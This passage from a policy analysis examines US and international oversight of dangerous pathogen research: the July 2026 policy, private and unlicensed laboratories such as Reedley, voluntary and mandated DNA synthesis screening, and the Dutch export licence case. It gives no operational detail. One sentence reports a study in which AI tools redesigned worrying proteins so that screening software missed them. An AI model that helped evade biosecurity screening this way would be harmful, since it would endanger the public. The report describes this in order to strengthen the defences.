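The recommendation in the fourth step does not appear to bind the funder. Under the policy, it should "inform the funding agency's decisions", and nothing in the text gives the body a veto. But the agency must wait for the review, and the ban on dangerous research applies whatever the body recommends, so an agency that overruled a negative recommendation would have to argue that the project fell outside the ban. The body has yet to write its charter and procedures, and these could make overruling it harder.

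The new procedure corrects some of the faults that GAO found in the old one. It applies to every federal funder of life-science research, whereas only HHS set up a review after 2017. The new review body must publicly report its recommendations each year. Most importantly, it can look for missed projects by auditing negative attestations, in which scientists state that their work falls outside the policy. The HHS review group had no comparable power to check projects that funders had not referred to it.

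How much this deters people will depend on how many audits take place. The policy says the body "may" audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, so it could comply by auditing none. In the earlier example, an experiment was worth $2 million to a laboratory. If the body audited 25% of attestations and recognised every false one among them, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million to outweigh that gain. If it audited 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

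The maximum penalty is the loss of current funding and five years' eligibility, which could cost a big research university far more than $8 million. An institution can face it for a deliberately false attestation or for failing to recognise and report an unexpected result. But an auditor who reads an attestation may not learn what happened later in the laboratory, and a funder may hesitate to impose a penalty that would also hurt hundreds of uninvolved scientists.

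Scientists also need to know what they are attesting to. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but one expert could still draw the line at 1% and another at 10%. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria. Without them, scientists who fear the penalties may flag harmless projects, which could leave the review body less time for the dangerous ones.

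### Missed deadlines and paused research

Federal agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. By early December there was no public sign that the body existed. Agencies could have appointed its members without an announcement, but a November 17 summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) does not mention the body either.

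NIH's guidance was still pending in late November, according to the Harvard bulletin. The policy is inconsistent about this deadline, because elsewhere it allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for agency-specific guidance. Universities have to prepare in the meantime. In *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026), the University of Nebraska–Lincoln told its scientists to expect full implementation by January 17.

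The delay prolongs the suspension that began in 2025, which will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Even projects that the new reviewers would consider safe enough to fund therefore remain on hold.

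## Privately funded research: what the rules cover, and what counts and surveys show

Most federal rules on risky biology don't cover companies that pay for their own experiments. How much this matters depends on how many laboratories fall outside the rules and what work they do. Researchers have rough estimates of the number of these laboratories but very little evidence about their work.

### What each rule covers

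| Rule | Federally funded project | Privately funded project at an institution that takes federal money | Laboratory with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Binding for listed pathogens and toxins | Binding for listed pathogens and toxins | Binding for listed pathogens and toxins |
| Import permits | Required for infectious agents from abroad | Required | Required |
| NIH Guidelines | Binding if NIH supports genetic engineering research at the institution | Binding on the same condition | Voluntary |
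| July 2026 policy | Ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, with outside review of potential cases | The institution must look for such work and report it each year, but there is no ban | "Strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight |
| Federal biosafety manual | Advisory, though some grants require it | Usually advisory | Advisory |

Other laws also apply to private laboratories. Federal workplace rules protect staff from pathogens in blood, states license clinical laboratories, and a few cities add their own restrictions. Cambridge has an ordinance on genetic engineering, and San Carlos, California, banned laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels in June 2023, according to CalMatters (2023). But most of these laws concern how people handle a pathogen, and they rarely require anyone to consider whether an experiment is worth its risks.

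The July 2026 U.S. Government policy changed the rules most for privately funded research at institutions that take federal money. An institution with any federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. The institution reports to its main federal funder, which forwards the information to the White House and treats it as confidential business information where appropriate. The policy counts companies as institutions, so a company with a single federal life-science grant must do the same for all its life-science research.

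Institutions are required only to find and report the work, and are encouraged to plan how to stop it. A university could in principle report a dangerous privately funded project every year and continue it. Few are likely to do so, because they would risk their relationship with a funder they depend on.

Officials acknowledge in the policy's first footnote that "statutory action is required" to go further. The May 2025 executive order set a 180-day deadline, November 1, 2025, for the strategy on research without federal funding and a proposal for any new law it needed. More than eight months after that date, officials still described regulation and legislation in the footnote as options to explore.

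Officials might be able to cover some private laboratories under existing law. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) advised that they would have to find the best legal approach and then write regulations. Its example was the federal rules on human subjects, which can bind private companies if an agency already regulates their research. That approach works for a company testing a drug on patients, because the FDA regulates the drug, but it would be harder to apply to early laboratory work on a pathogen, which often has no regulator.

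### How much research is private?

In *Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research* (2024), Greene, Cerles and Casagrande make the most direct attempt to measure this research. They did the work at Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens is private. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the firm's 2023 report, *Characterizing Private-Sector Research on Human Pathogens in the United States*.

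*The Danger of ‘Invisible’ Biolabs Across the U.S.* (Greene, 2023) gave a second estimate from the same project, that about a quarter of the private organisations doing this research were "invisible", meaning they took no government money and did not work with select agents.

If invisible organisations do as much research on average as other private ones, multiplying the two fractions puts their share of all US human pathogen research at about 6%. The assumption is needed because the first fraction is a share of research activity and the second is a share of organisations. If invisible organisations do half as much each, their share is under 4%, and if they do twice as much, it is 10%. Most of this research is probably ordinary work, such as testing drugs and diagnostic kits, so the share of *dangerous* research that is invisible could be much higher or lower.

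In 2017, the Government Accountability Office found that 16% of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, were private or commercial, according to CalMatters. This is lower than the private share of pathogen research as a whole, which weakly suggests that companies do less of the riskier work. However, the two figures are several years apart, and only the older one counts laboratories.

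Any such count will probably miss some laboratories, since a private laboratory without select agents generally doesn't have to tell federal officials what it is working on. These estimates also predate the 2026 ban, which gives scientists who lose federal funding a new reason to seek private money. If many of them find it, the private share of dangerous research will grow, even if the private share of all pathogen research hardly changes.

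### What biosafety staff report

In March and April 2024, researchers surveyed people who manage biosafety and biosecurity at American institutions. They wrote to 1,096 people, and 541 answered at least some of the questions. Excluding 21 who worked abroad left 520 respondents, 74 of whom worked for for-profit organisations. The table shows the share who answered yes to each of three questions, among those who answered yes or no.

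| Question | Public institutions | Private nonprofits | For-profit organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your workplace do research subject to the federal dual-use policy? | 43% (89 of 209) | 27% (25 of 92) | 18% (9 of 49) |
| Does it do research that may create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen? | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| Does it review experiments that the dual-use policy does not cover? | 46% (76 of 166) | 52% (43 of 83) | 27% (12 of 44) |

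The first question asked only about research subject to the policy, which at that time covered 15 agents and worked through federal funding. A company with no federal money could truthfully answer no even if it did the same experiments as a university. The answers may therefore overstate how much less dual-use research companies do than public institutions.

The second question was about the research itself, and the differences between sectors were not statistically significant. But the for-profit figure of 18% represents only about eight people. Even if the for-profit respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%, so the survey can't establish that companies do this work as often as universities.

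About 60 respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said their workplace did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Federal reviewers had seen only four such projects since 2017. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist who helped design that review at the White House, discussed the mismatch in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*. He thought that either biosafety officers were unsure what the policy covered or a lot of research was going ahead without a review it needed, but he did not know which.

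Private funding may also explain some of the mismatch, because the review covered only proposals for federal money. Its share is probably small, since most respondents who said yes worked for public institutions or nonprofits. Some of their projects may have been privately funded, but the survey did not record who paid for each one.

The third question bears most directly on self-governance. For-profit organisations were clearly less likely to review experiments when no policy required it. This might be because they care less, or because they have fewer staff. Among respondents from one-person biosafety teams, 20% said their institution did these extra reviews, compared with 56% of those from teams of five or more. The researchers analysed sector and team size separately, so their results can't show which matters more.

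Legal force may affect how much institutions spend on oversight. Academic respondents rated their financial support for select agent oversight at 2.87 out of 5 on average. They rated it 2.13 for the dual-use policy and 1.83 for the policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens, neither of which was a law. The select agent rules are also older and better known, which could explain part of the difference.

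All of these are people's own reports about their employers, and respondents may have understood the definitions differently. Some worked at the same institution, and only 67 said that their workplace received no federal money. The sample came from a professional association for biosafety staff and from NIH's list of biosafety committee contacts, so a company with neither a biosafety officer nor a registered committee had little chance of being included. The survey therefore mainly covers private organisations that already take biosafety seriously.

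In 2009 the National Research Council reported that about 15% of the American life scientists who responded to a survey had changed their behaviour because of worries about misuse, for example by dropping a project or not sharing results. This is some evidence that scientists restrain themselves without being told to, but the response rate was low, and scientists who worried about misuse may have been more likely to reply.

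### Horsepox and the argument about who pays

In an article that Undark quotes, Epstein argues that the rules should cover research funded by foundations and companies because the risks of an experiment "do not disappear merely because no government funds are involved".

The main reply is that companies may do very little of this research. Making a pathogen more dangerous seldom leads to a product, and it exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity. NIH has traditionally funded such work in the United States, and Epstein himself was not sure that companies do any of it.

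The reply doesn't contradict Epstein's point, which was about the risk of each experiment, not the number of experiments. If there are few private projects, a law covering them would prevent less harm, but a narrow one would also burden few companies. The number also matters less if a single laboratory's mistake could cause a pandemic. The reply is a better argument against a broad law, which could burden the quarter of pathogen research that is private in order to catch a handful of projects.

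At least one company has had a commercial reason to sponsor research that alarmed security specialists. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature. The American company Tonix had paid for the work because it wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine.

According to *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, nobody had overseen the project's dual-use risks. A dual-use committee at the journal, *PLoS One*, reviewed the manuscript before publication, but the experiment was already over, as it had been when the NSABB received the H5N1 papers. The article also argues that the company's scientific and commercial reasons were weaker than they appeared, and that no one, including the journal's committee, had challenged them.

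A company has an interest in overstating its product's benefits, which is a good reason for someone else to check its claims. We can't tell whether an earlier review would have stopped the project, since a safer smallpox vaccine would be valuable and reviewers might have accepted the company's case. The synthesis also took place in Canada, so it is only a partial test of American rules.

The July 2026 policy would close some of this gap for American laboratories. Re-creating an extinct pathogen is one of its seven listed outcomes, and the harms it covers include hazardous information. A similar project with federal funding might therefore fall under the ban. A company with no federal money would still need no dual-use review to do the same work in its own laboratory, unless the pathogen was a select agent.

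### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer named Jesalyn Harper noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse in Reedley, California, a town of about 26,000 people. Inside she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, was a fugitive from Canada who lived under a false name and sold faulty COVID-19 tests, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*.

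Some rules did apply to the laboratory. Greene notes that it broke state and local codes on registering clinical laboratories and managing medical waste, and had probably broken federal workplace rules too. But those rules relied on the laboratory to report to the authorities, and it never did. The Reedley case therefore exposed weak detection as well as gaps in what the rules covered. A federal licensing law would also have relied on laboratories to come forward, unless inspectors looked for those that had not applied.

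Even after Harper's discovery, federal officials learned little about what the laboratory held. Staff from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited in May 2023 and read the labels on the vials. They listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and reported no evidence of select agents. They did not test any samples, although many vials had coded labels or no labels at all, and local officials offered to pay for testing.

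In an email the committee obtained, the CDC said that most of the material it could identify was outside its authority or not a serious threat to public health. A CDC official later told the city that the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent, a claim the committee thought was wrong.

Local officials also reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola". There was no photograph of the label, and nobody tested the contents before contractors destroyed them under a court order. Nobody can now establish what was in the freezer or in most of the vials.

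A law would probably have been most useful at the point of sale. American laboratories had supplied many of Zhu's pathogens, and the committee found that sellers had no duty to check buyers of anything other than select agents. Buyers of some cold medicines, by contrast, have to show identification. Zhu might well have ignored a licensing rule, but a supplier required to check for a licence could have refused to sell to him.

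Another reason Epstein gives for a law is that it would let police investigate privately funded work on pandemic pathogens. He told Undark that without a select agent rule, police could not investigate a neighbour who kept a barrel of anthrax in the basement, because keeping it would not be a crime.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraudulently selling $3.8 million worth of tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). The 12 counts listed in KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* were for fraud, misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA, and none was for keeping pathogens. In August the court postponed his sentencing so that his lawyers could ask for a new trial (ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026)), and in October it postponed the sentencing again (KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing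 for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026)).

By then, investigators had found a second suspected laboratory, in a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu. Officials learned of it from someone who worked there, after visitors had reported falling seriously ill. Investigators took more than 1,000 samples, but the FBI said in March 2026 that many had degraded too much to identify with certainty (Howell, 2026, *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*). Zhu had been in custody since 2023, so the house may have gone unnoticed for more than two years.

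These cases are good evidence that someone can keep dangerous pathogens in an American town without federal officials knowing, but much weaker evidence about private *research*. The committee found signs that someone may have tested one pathogen on the mice, but it could not determine the purpose. It also concluded that, apart from the reported Ebola label, the named pathogens did not fit a weapons programme. Both sites had links to the same man. Greene points out that many private laboratories have voluntarily adopted excellent safety practices.

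### Lawsuits, insurers, customers and contracts

An unregulated company still has reasons to be careful. The most general is liability, since people who catch a disease from its laboratory can sue. Epstein doubts that a court would accept the defence that nobody could have foreseen an escape, but he mentions others that might work better, such as having followed accepted standards of care. That possible defence gives companies a reason to follow the federal biosafety manual, even though it is only advisory.

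Liability works best for small accidents with an obvious cause, such as a technician becoming infected at work. After a large outbreak, victims would have to prove which laboratory the pathogen came from, and the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests how hard that could be.

Epstein suggests that insurers could look more closely at this research. They might inspect laboratories or charge careless ones higher premiums, as insurers helped to do in nuclear power. But the law requires nuclear operators to carry liability insurance, and private laboratories face no comparable requirement to insure against an outbreak.

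Limits on insurance payouts also weaken the incentive. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and covers the hypothetical experiment described earlier, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The insurer's expected loss is $10,000, while the expected harm to the public is $100 million. The insurer would have little reason to spend much on checking the laboratory, and the premium would hardly affect a company that expected to gain $2 million.

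Customers can also expose a bad laboratory. A customer's lawsuit against Zhu's company led to a court-ordered inspection of its Fresno premises in 2022. Inspectors found an unsanitary warehouse with pathogens and toxins stored in juice and soda containers, according to KTNV. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name. Victims testified that their tests lacked parts and could not detect COVID-19. Customers can notice such defects, but they rarely see how a company stores its pathogens.

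The July 2026 policy's warning about future contracts probably most influences large drug and vaccine companies, which may want to sell to the government in an emergency. However, companies with no federal money have no duty to report dangerous research, so officials would often be unable to tell which had ignored the warning.

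## Voluntary screening of DNA orders by the companies that fill them

The laboratories that supplied many of Zhu's pathogens had no duty to check who he was. Companies that make DNA to order also have no general legal duty to check their customers, but many of the largest do. This voluntary screening is probably the clearest case in biology of a commercial industry governing itself, and outsiders can test how well it works by placing orders.

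### What the companies promise

Biologists often design a DNA sequence on a computer and buy it from a company that makes it. Gene synthesis screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, explains this follow-up in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

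*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history as a series of reactive steps. After scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private groups wrote screening software that companies could use voluntarily. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a piece of a dangerous virus's DNA, which brought the subject much more attention, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

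Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They agreed to screen orders and customers under a common protocol. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but EBRC found that the consortium does not retest members. Members therefore largely attest to their own compliance, as members of Responsible Care did in its early years.

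### How much of the market screens

The founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said they held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium later gave the same figure for its larger membership, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. Because the two figures add up to 100%, the estimate may be derived from the consortium's claim rather than from a separate count.

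The share looks much smaller when we count companies. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, and there are roughly 200 gene synthesis companies worldwide, according to the think tank IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Members would then be about one company in nine, although the two figures are four years apart and some non-members also screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money.

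Capacity is a good measure of how many ordinary orders get checked. For misuse, the number of companies matters more, since a refused customer can try another seller. Independent test purchases have found that screening is very uneven, and that some companies that claim to screen do it inadequately. The method of one 2025 study was hotly disputed, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion. Those results remain unpublished partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't use them to work out a failure rate.

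Gammack argues that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP's guide, written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, is more hopeful. In its model, going from 10% to 20% of companies screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly above 50–60%. The guide sets a 2030 target of 80% of companies screening, with 90% able to recognise dangerous orders. If both targets were met and a would-be attacker chose a company at random, the company would have about a 72% chance of recognising the order (0.8 × 0.9). With only 20% of companies screening, the chance would be 18%.

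The disagreement is mostly about whether an attacker can tell which companies screen. The guide compares screening to hidden tracking devices in cars, which cut thefts sharply in some American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had them. But car thieves steal repeatedly and risk being caught each time, while someone planning an attack might need only one order to succeed.

This also makes it harder to enforce the rules through reputation, which is one of the few means of enforcement a voluntary scheme has. Publishing a list of companies that screen well would reward them and embarrass the rest, but it would also show attackers which companies to try.

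### Why a company might not screen

Sequence screening is cheap, and several free tools exist. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look at their publications, their employer and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. A human check of a new customer who orders once would cost 7–20% of the price, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

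The bigger cost may be lost business. Screening delays some orders, and Gammack points out that a company that skips it may win the sale. Almost all of the benefit of screening goes to the public, and without good records it would be hard to trace misused DNA to its maker. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so many companies think the risk is small. Unscreened orders resemble factory pollution in these respects, and voluntary rules did little to reduce that pollution.

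Many large companies screen nonetheless. They can spread the cost over more orders, and they have more to lose if a scandal damages the industry's reputation. Some also sell to scientists with federal grants, whose purchases the government can control.

### The federal purchasing rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA companies in 2010. In April 2024 the White House added a condition to federal life-science funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers only had to attest that they screened.

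The new duties were due to start on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, the executive order on biological research told officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes its main changes:

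- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test both suppliers and the tools they use, so suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves.
- Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is a much stronger funding condition than the old one because someone other than the supplier will check the screening. But NIST's duties depend on whether money is available. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that the funding was assured.

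The policy still leaves out private buyers. A supplier that serves both private buyers and those the policy covers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. One that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

### The Senate bill and its penalties

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to close this gap in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders and customers, and would have to review those rules at least every two years.

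Officials would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem. The attorney general could sue violators, and courts could order them to comply or impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company.

Whether this would deter a careless company depends on the cost of screening as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose a company takes on 10,000 new customers a year. Checking them all by hand, at $14.04 each, would cost about $140,000. Damages of $750,000 would outweigh that saving only if the company had more than a 19% chance of paying them in a given year. With AI-assisted checks, the cost falls to about $12,000 and the necessary chance to 1.6%. Cheaper tools could therefore do as much for compliance as many more inspections. (This leaves out the sales a company loses by refusing customers.)

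Congress has not passed the bill. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which reached the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50. It would give NIST $5 million a year to develop voluntary standards with industry and scientists. Republicans on the House Science Committee presented it as a way to improve security "without heavy-handed regulation". Clearer standards would help companies that want to screen well, but would not make unwilling companies screen.

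### Britain and the European Union

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and buyers in October 2024. The government has since made mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act is mostly meant to reduce regulation, but it includes DNA screening as a core security measure. As an EU law, it would bind suppliers directly instead of working through research grants.

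| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Replaced |
| US policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers to US buyers | Not passed |
| British guidance of 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers, by law | Proposal |

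A British cost-benefit analysis, cited by both Hovde and colleagues and IFP, found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year, so screening would still break even if it prevented only 29% as much harm as the analysts assumed. That margin is useful but may not be enough, because nobody has good data on how often people would misuse synthetic DNA without screening.

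### Why leading companies want a law

Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill S. 3741, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies also signed FAI's June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The bill does not expressly require suppliers to keep records of orders, although regulators might be able to add that requirement.

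These companies already pay for screening, so a mandate would add little to their costs but a good deal to those of rivals that don't screen. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants the same rules to apply to every company. A mandate would also give companies some certainty. Nearly all the DNA suppliers and buyers interviewed by Hovde and colleagues said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough.

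The companies' self-interest is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong. If a safe company loses sales to a careless one, a rule that binds both can serve the safe company and the public.

### Objections to a mandate

Small companies might struggle more than large ones with the cost of a mandate. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the main policy challenges, meaning that established companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely because four companies already hold much of the bulk market through their manufacturing scale, while smaller ones compete on specialised products for which screening is a minor expense. Hovde and colleagues also note that free tools exist and that officials could require less paperwork from start-ups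 that work closely with their customers. Their reply is fairly convincing, though two of the three co-authors work for a group that campaigns for a mandate, and small companies would still need skilled staff to examine flagged orders.

False alarms could be a bigger burden on scientists. If one order in a million were malicious and software wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Companies now use different databases, so scientists can't easily predict which orders will be held up or what documents they will need to get them released. S. 3741 would offer faster review to established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. A common standard should also help, but stricter screening will always delay some legitimate work.

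Benchtop machines are harder to deal with because they make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. The November policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told reporters that this leaves out the many machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but the policy doesn't require it.

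American rules only partly influence foreign suppliers. About a third of gene synthesis companies are in China and a quarter in the United States. By January 2026 only one Chinese company had attested that it followed the 2024 framework. But access to American customers can change behaviour abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

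Screening could also become less effective as technology improves. In a study led by Microsoft researchers, AI tools redesigned worrying proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After developers improved the software, it missed only about 3%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026). In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the new policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio but warned that many current screening methods may need further repairs. They said they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough. A law that locked in today's methods could therefore do harm, which is a good reason for the bill's two-year reviews.

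### From DNA orders to experiments

DNA companies are easier to regulate than laboratories. There are only about 200 of them, they sell a product that officials can define, and inspectors can test them without visiting. Experiments involve no comparable sale that officials could regulate, and a biosafety committee's judgment is harder to test. A rule for DNA suppliers would affect some laboratories that take no federal money, but only when they buy DNA.

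Screening is also narrower than committee review, because a supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, not whether the experiment is worth its risks. The team that made horsepox would probably have passed, since it worked at a university and had a sponsor developing a vaccine. Screening is mainly a defence against people who want to do harm, but much of the argument over dual-use research concerns respected scientists with no such intent.

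The industry's support for a law is also limited evidence of how laboratories would view regulation. DNA companies already mostly follow the rule they are asking for, much like the university virologists who agreed that privately funded research should meet the same standards as their own. A laboratory that would have to give up a valuable experiment has much less reason to ask for regulation. But the consortium did give officials a tested protocol to build on, and voluntary schemes in other fields could do the same even if many organisations never join.

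## Research that crosses borders

Foreign DNA suppliers sometimes adopt American screening rules to keep American customers. Foreign laboratories have less reason to follow American rules on experiments. The NSABB's advice doesn't bind them, and funding conditions bind them only if they take American money. That money often arrives as a subaward, so another organisation stands between the funder and the experiment. Researchers can also take risky work abroad, as Martin Cline did when he carried out his gene transfer experiments in Italy and Israel.

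### The Dutch export licence

Ron Fouchier modified the H5N1 virus in Rotterdam, but NIH paid for the work, which gave American officials considerable influence over how he did it. In a letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport explained that Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, had to meet both Dutch and American rules, and that the American rules went further. CDC inspectors had visited in February 2011 to check biosafety, security, training and emergency procedures. The Dutch environment ministry had licensed the genetic engineering, but it considered only whether the work was safe, not whether it was desirable or should be published.

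Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no law designed for that, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen. They turned to a 2009 European Union regulation on exports of items with both civil and military uses. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, explains that the regulation applied to the paper because H5 bird flu viruses were on its list, its controls covered technical information as well as goods, and sending a manuscript to *Science* in the United States counted as an export. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine if he deliberately sent the manuscript without a licence. No European government had required an export licence for a journal submission before.

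The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) reports that thirty experts met in The Hague on April 23, 2012, to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier then applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it on April 27, citing the NSABB's revised advice in favour of publication as one of its reasons. An advisory board can therefore influence a foreign government that wants its opinion, although the Dutch might well have made the same decision without the NSABB's advice.

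The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. Fouchier's lawyer argued that the methods were already public and that the work was basic research, both of which the regulation exempts. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the study went beyond known methods, that producing an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

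In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The lower court should not have heard the case, because the centre had received its licence and so had suffered no harm. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence for it.

The government told parliament that October that the ruling left export controls in place and that scientists still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015). But van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis. He told The Trench that a scientist could test the question in court, either before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

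The export rules carried criminal penalties and covered research regardless of who paid for it. But they applied only after the experiment was over, and only when information left the European Union. Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though foreign readers could see it online within minutes.

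The Dutch government also had to choose between full publication and none. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete paper only to named scientists with a legitimate need for it. This would provide the system for sharing the details that the NSABB's original advice lacked. Such permits might work for a few dozen recipients, but a leak would become more likely as the list grew.

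*Antipodal Biosecurity* (Smith and Kamradt-Scott, 2014) argues that publication is probably the least practical stage at which to regulate research, and that governments should attach conditions to funding instead. Héau (2025) notes in a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that universities still find export controls difficult to apply. The Rotterdam case supports the argument for acting earlier, but NIH funded that work and did not raise the problem of publication until the results were ready.

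### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would start to infect people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute. EcoHealth was responsible for monitoring the institute, and NIH for monitoring EcoHealth.

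NIH and EcoHealth Alliance did not effectively monitor three NIH awards to EcoHealth, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The awards were worth about $8 million, including $1.8 million that went to eight subrecipients. The auditors did not assess the science, and their findings do not settle the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

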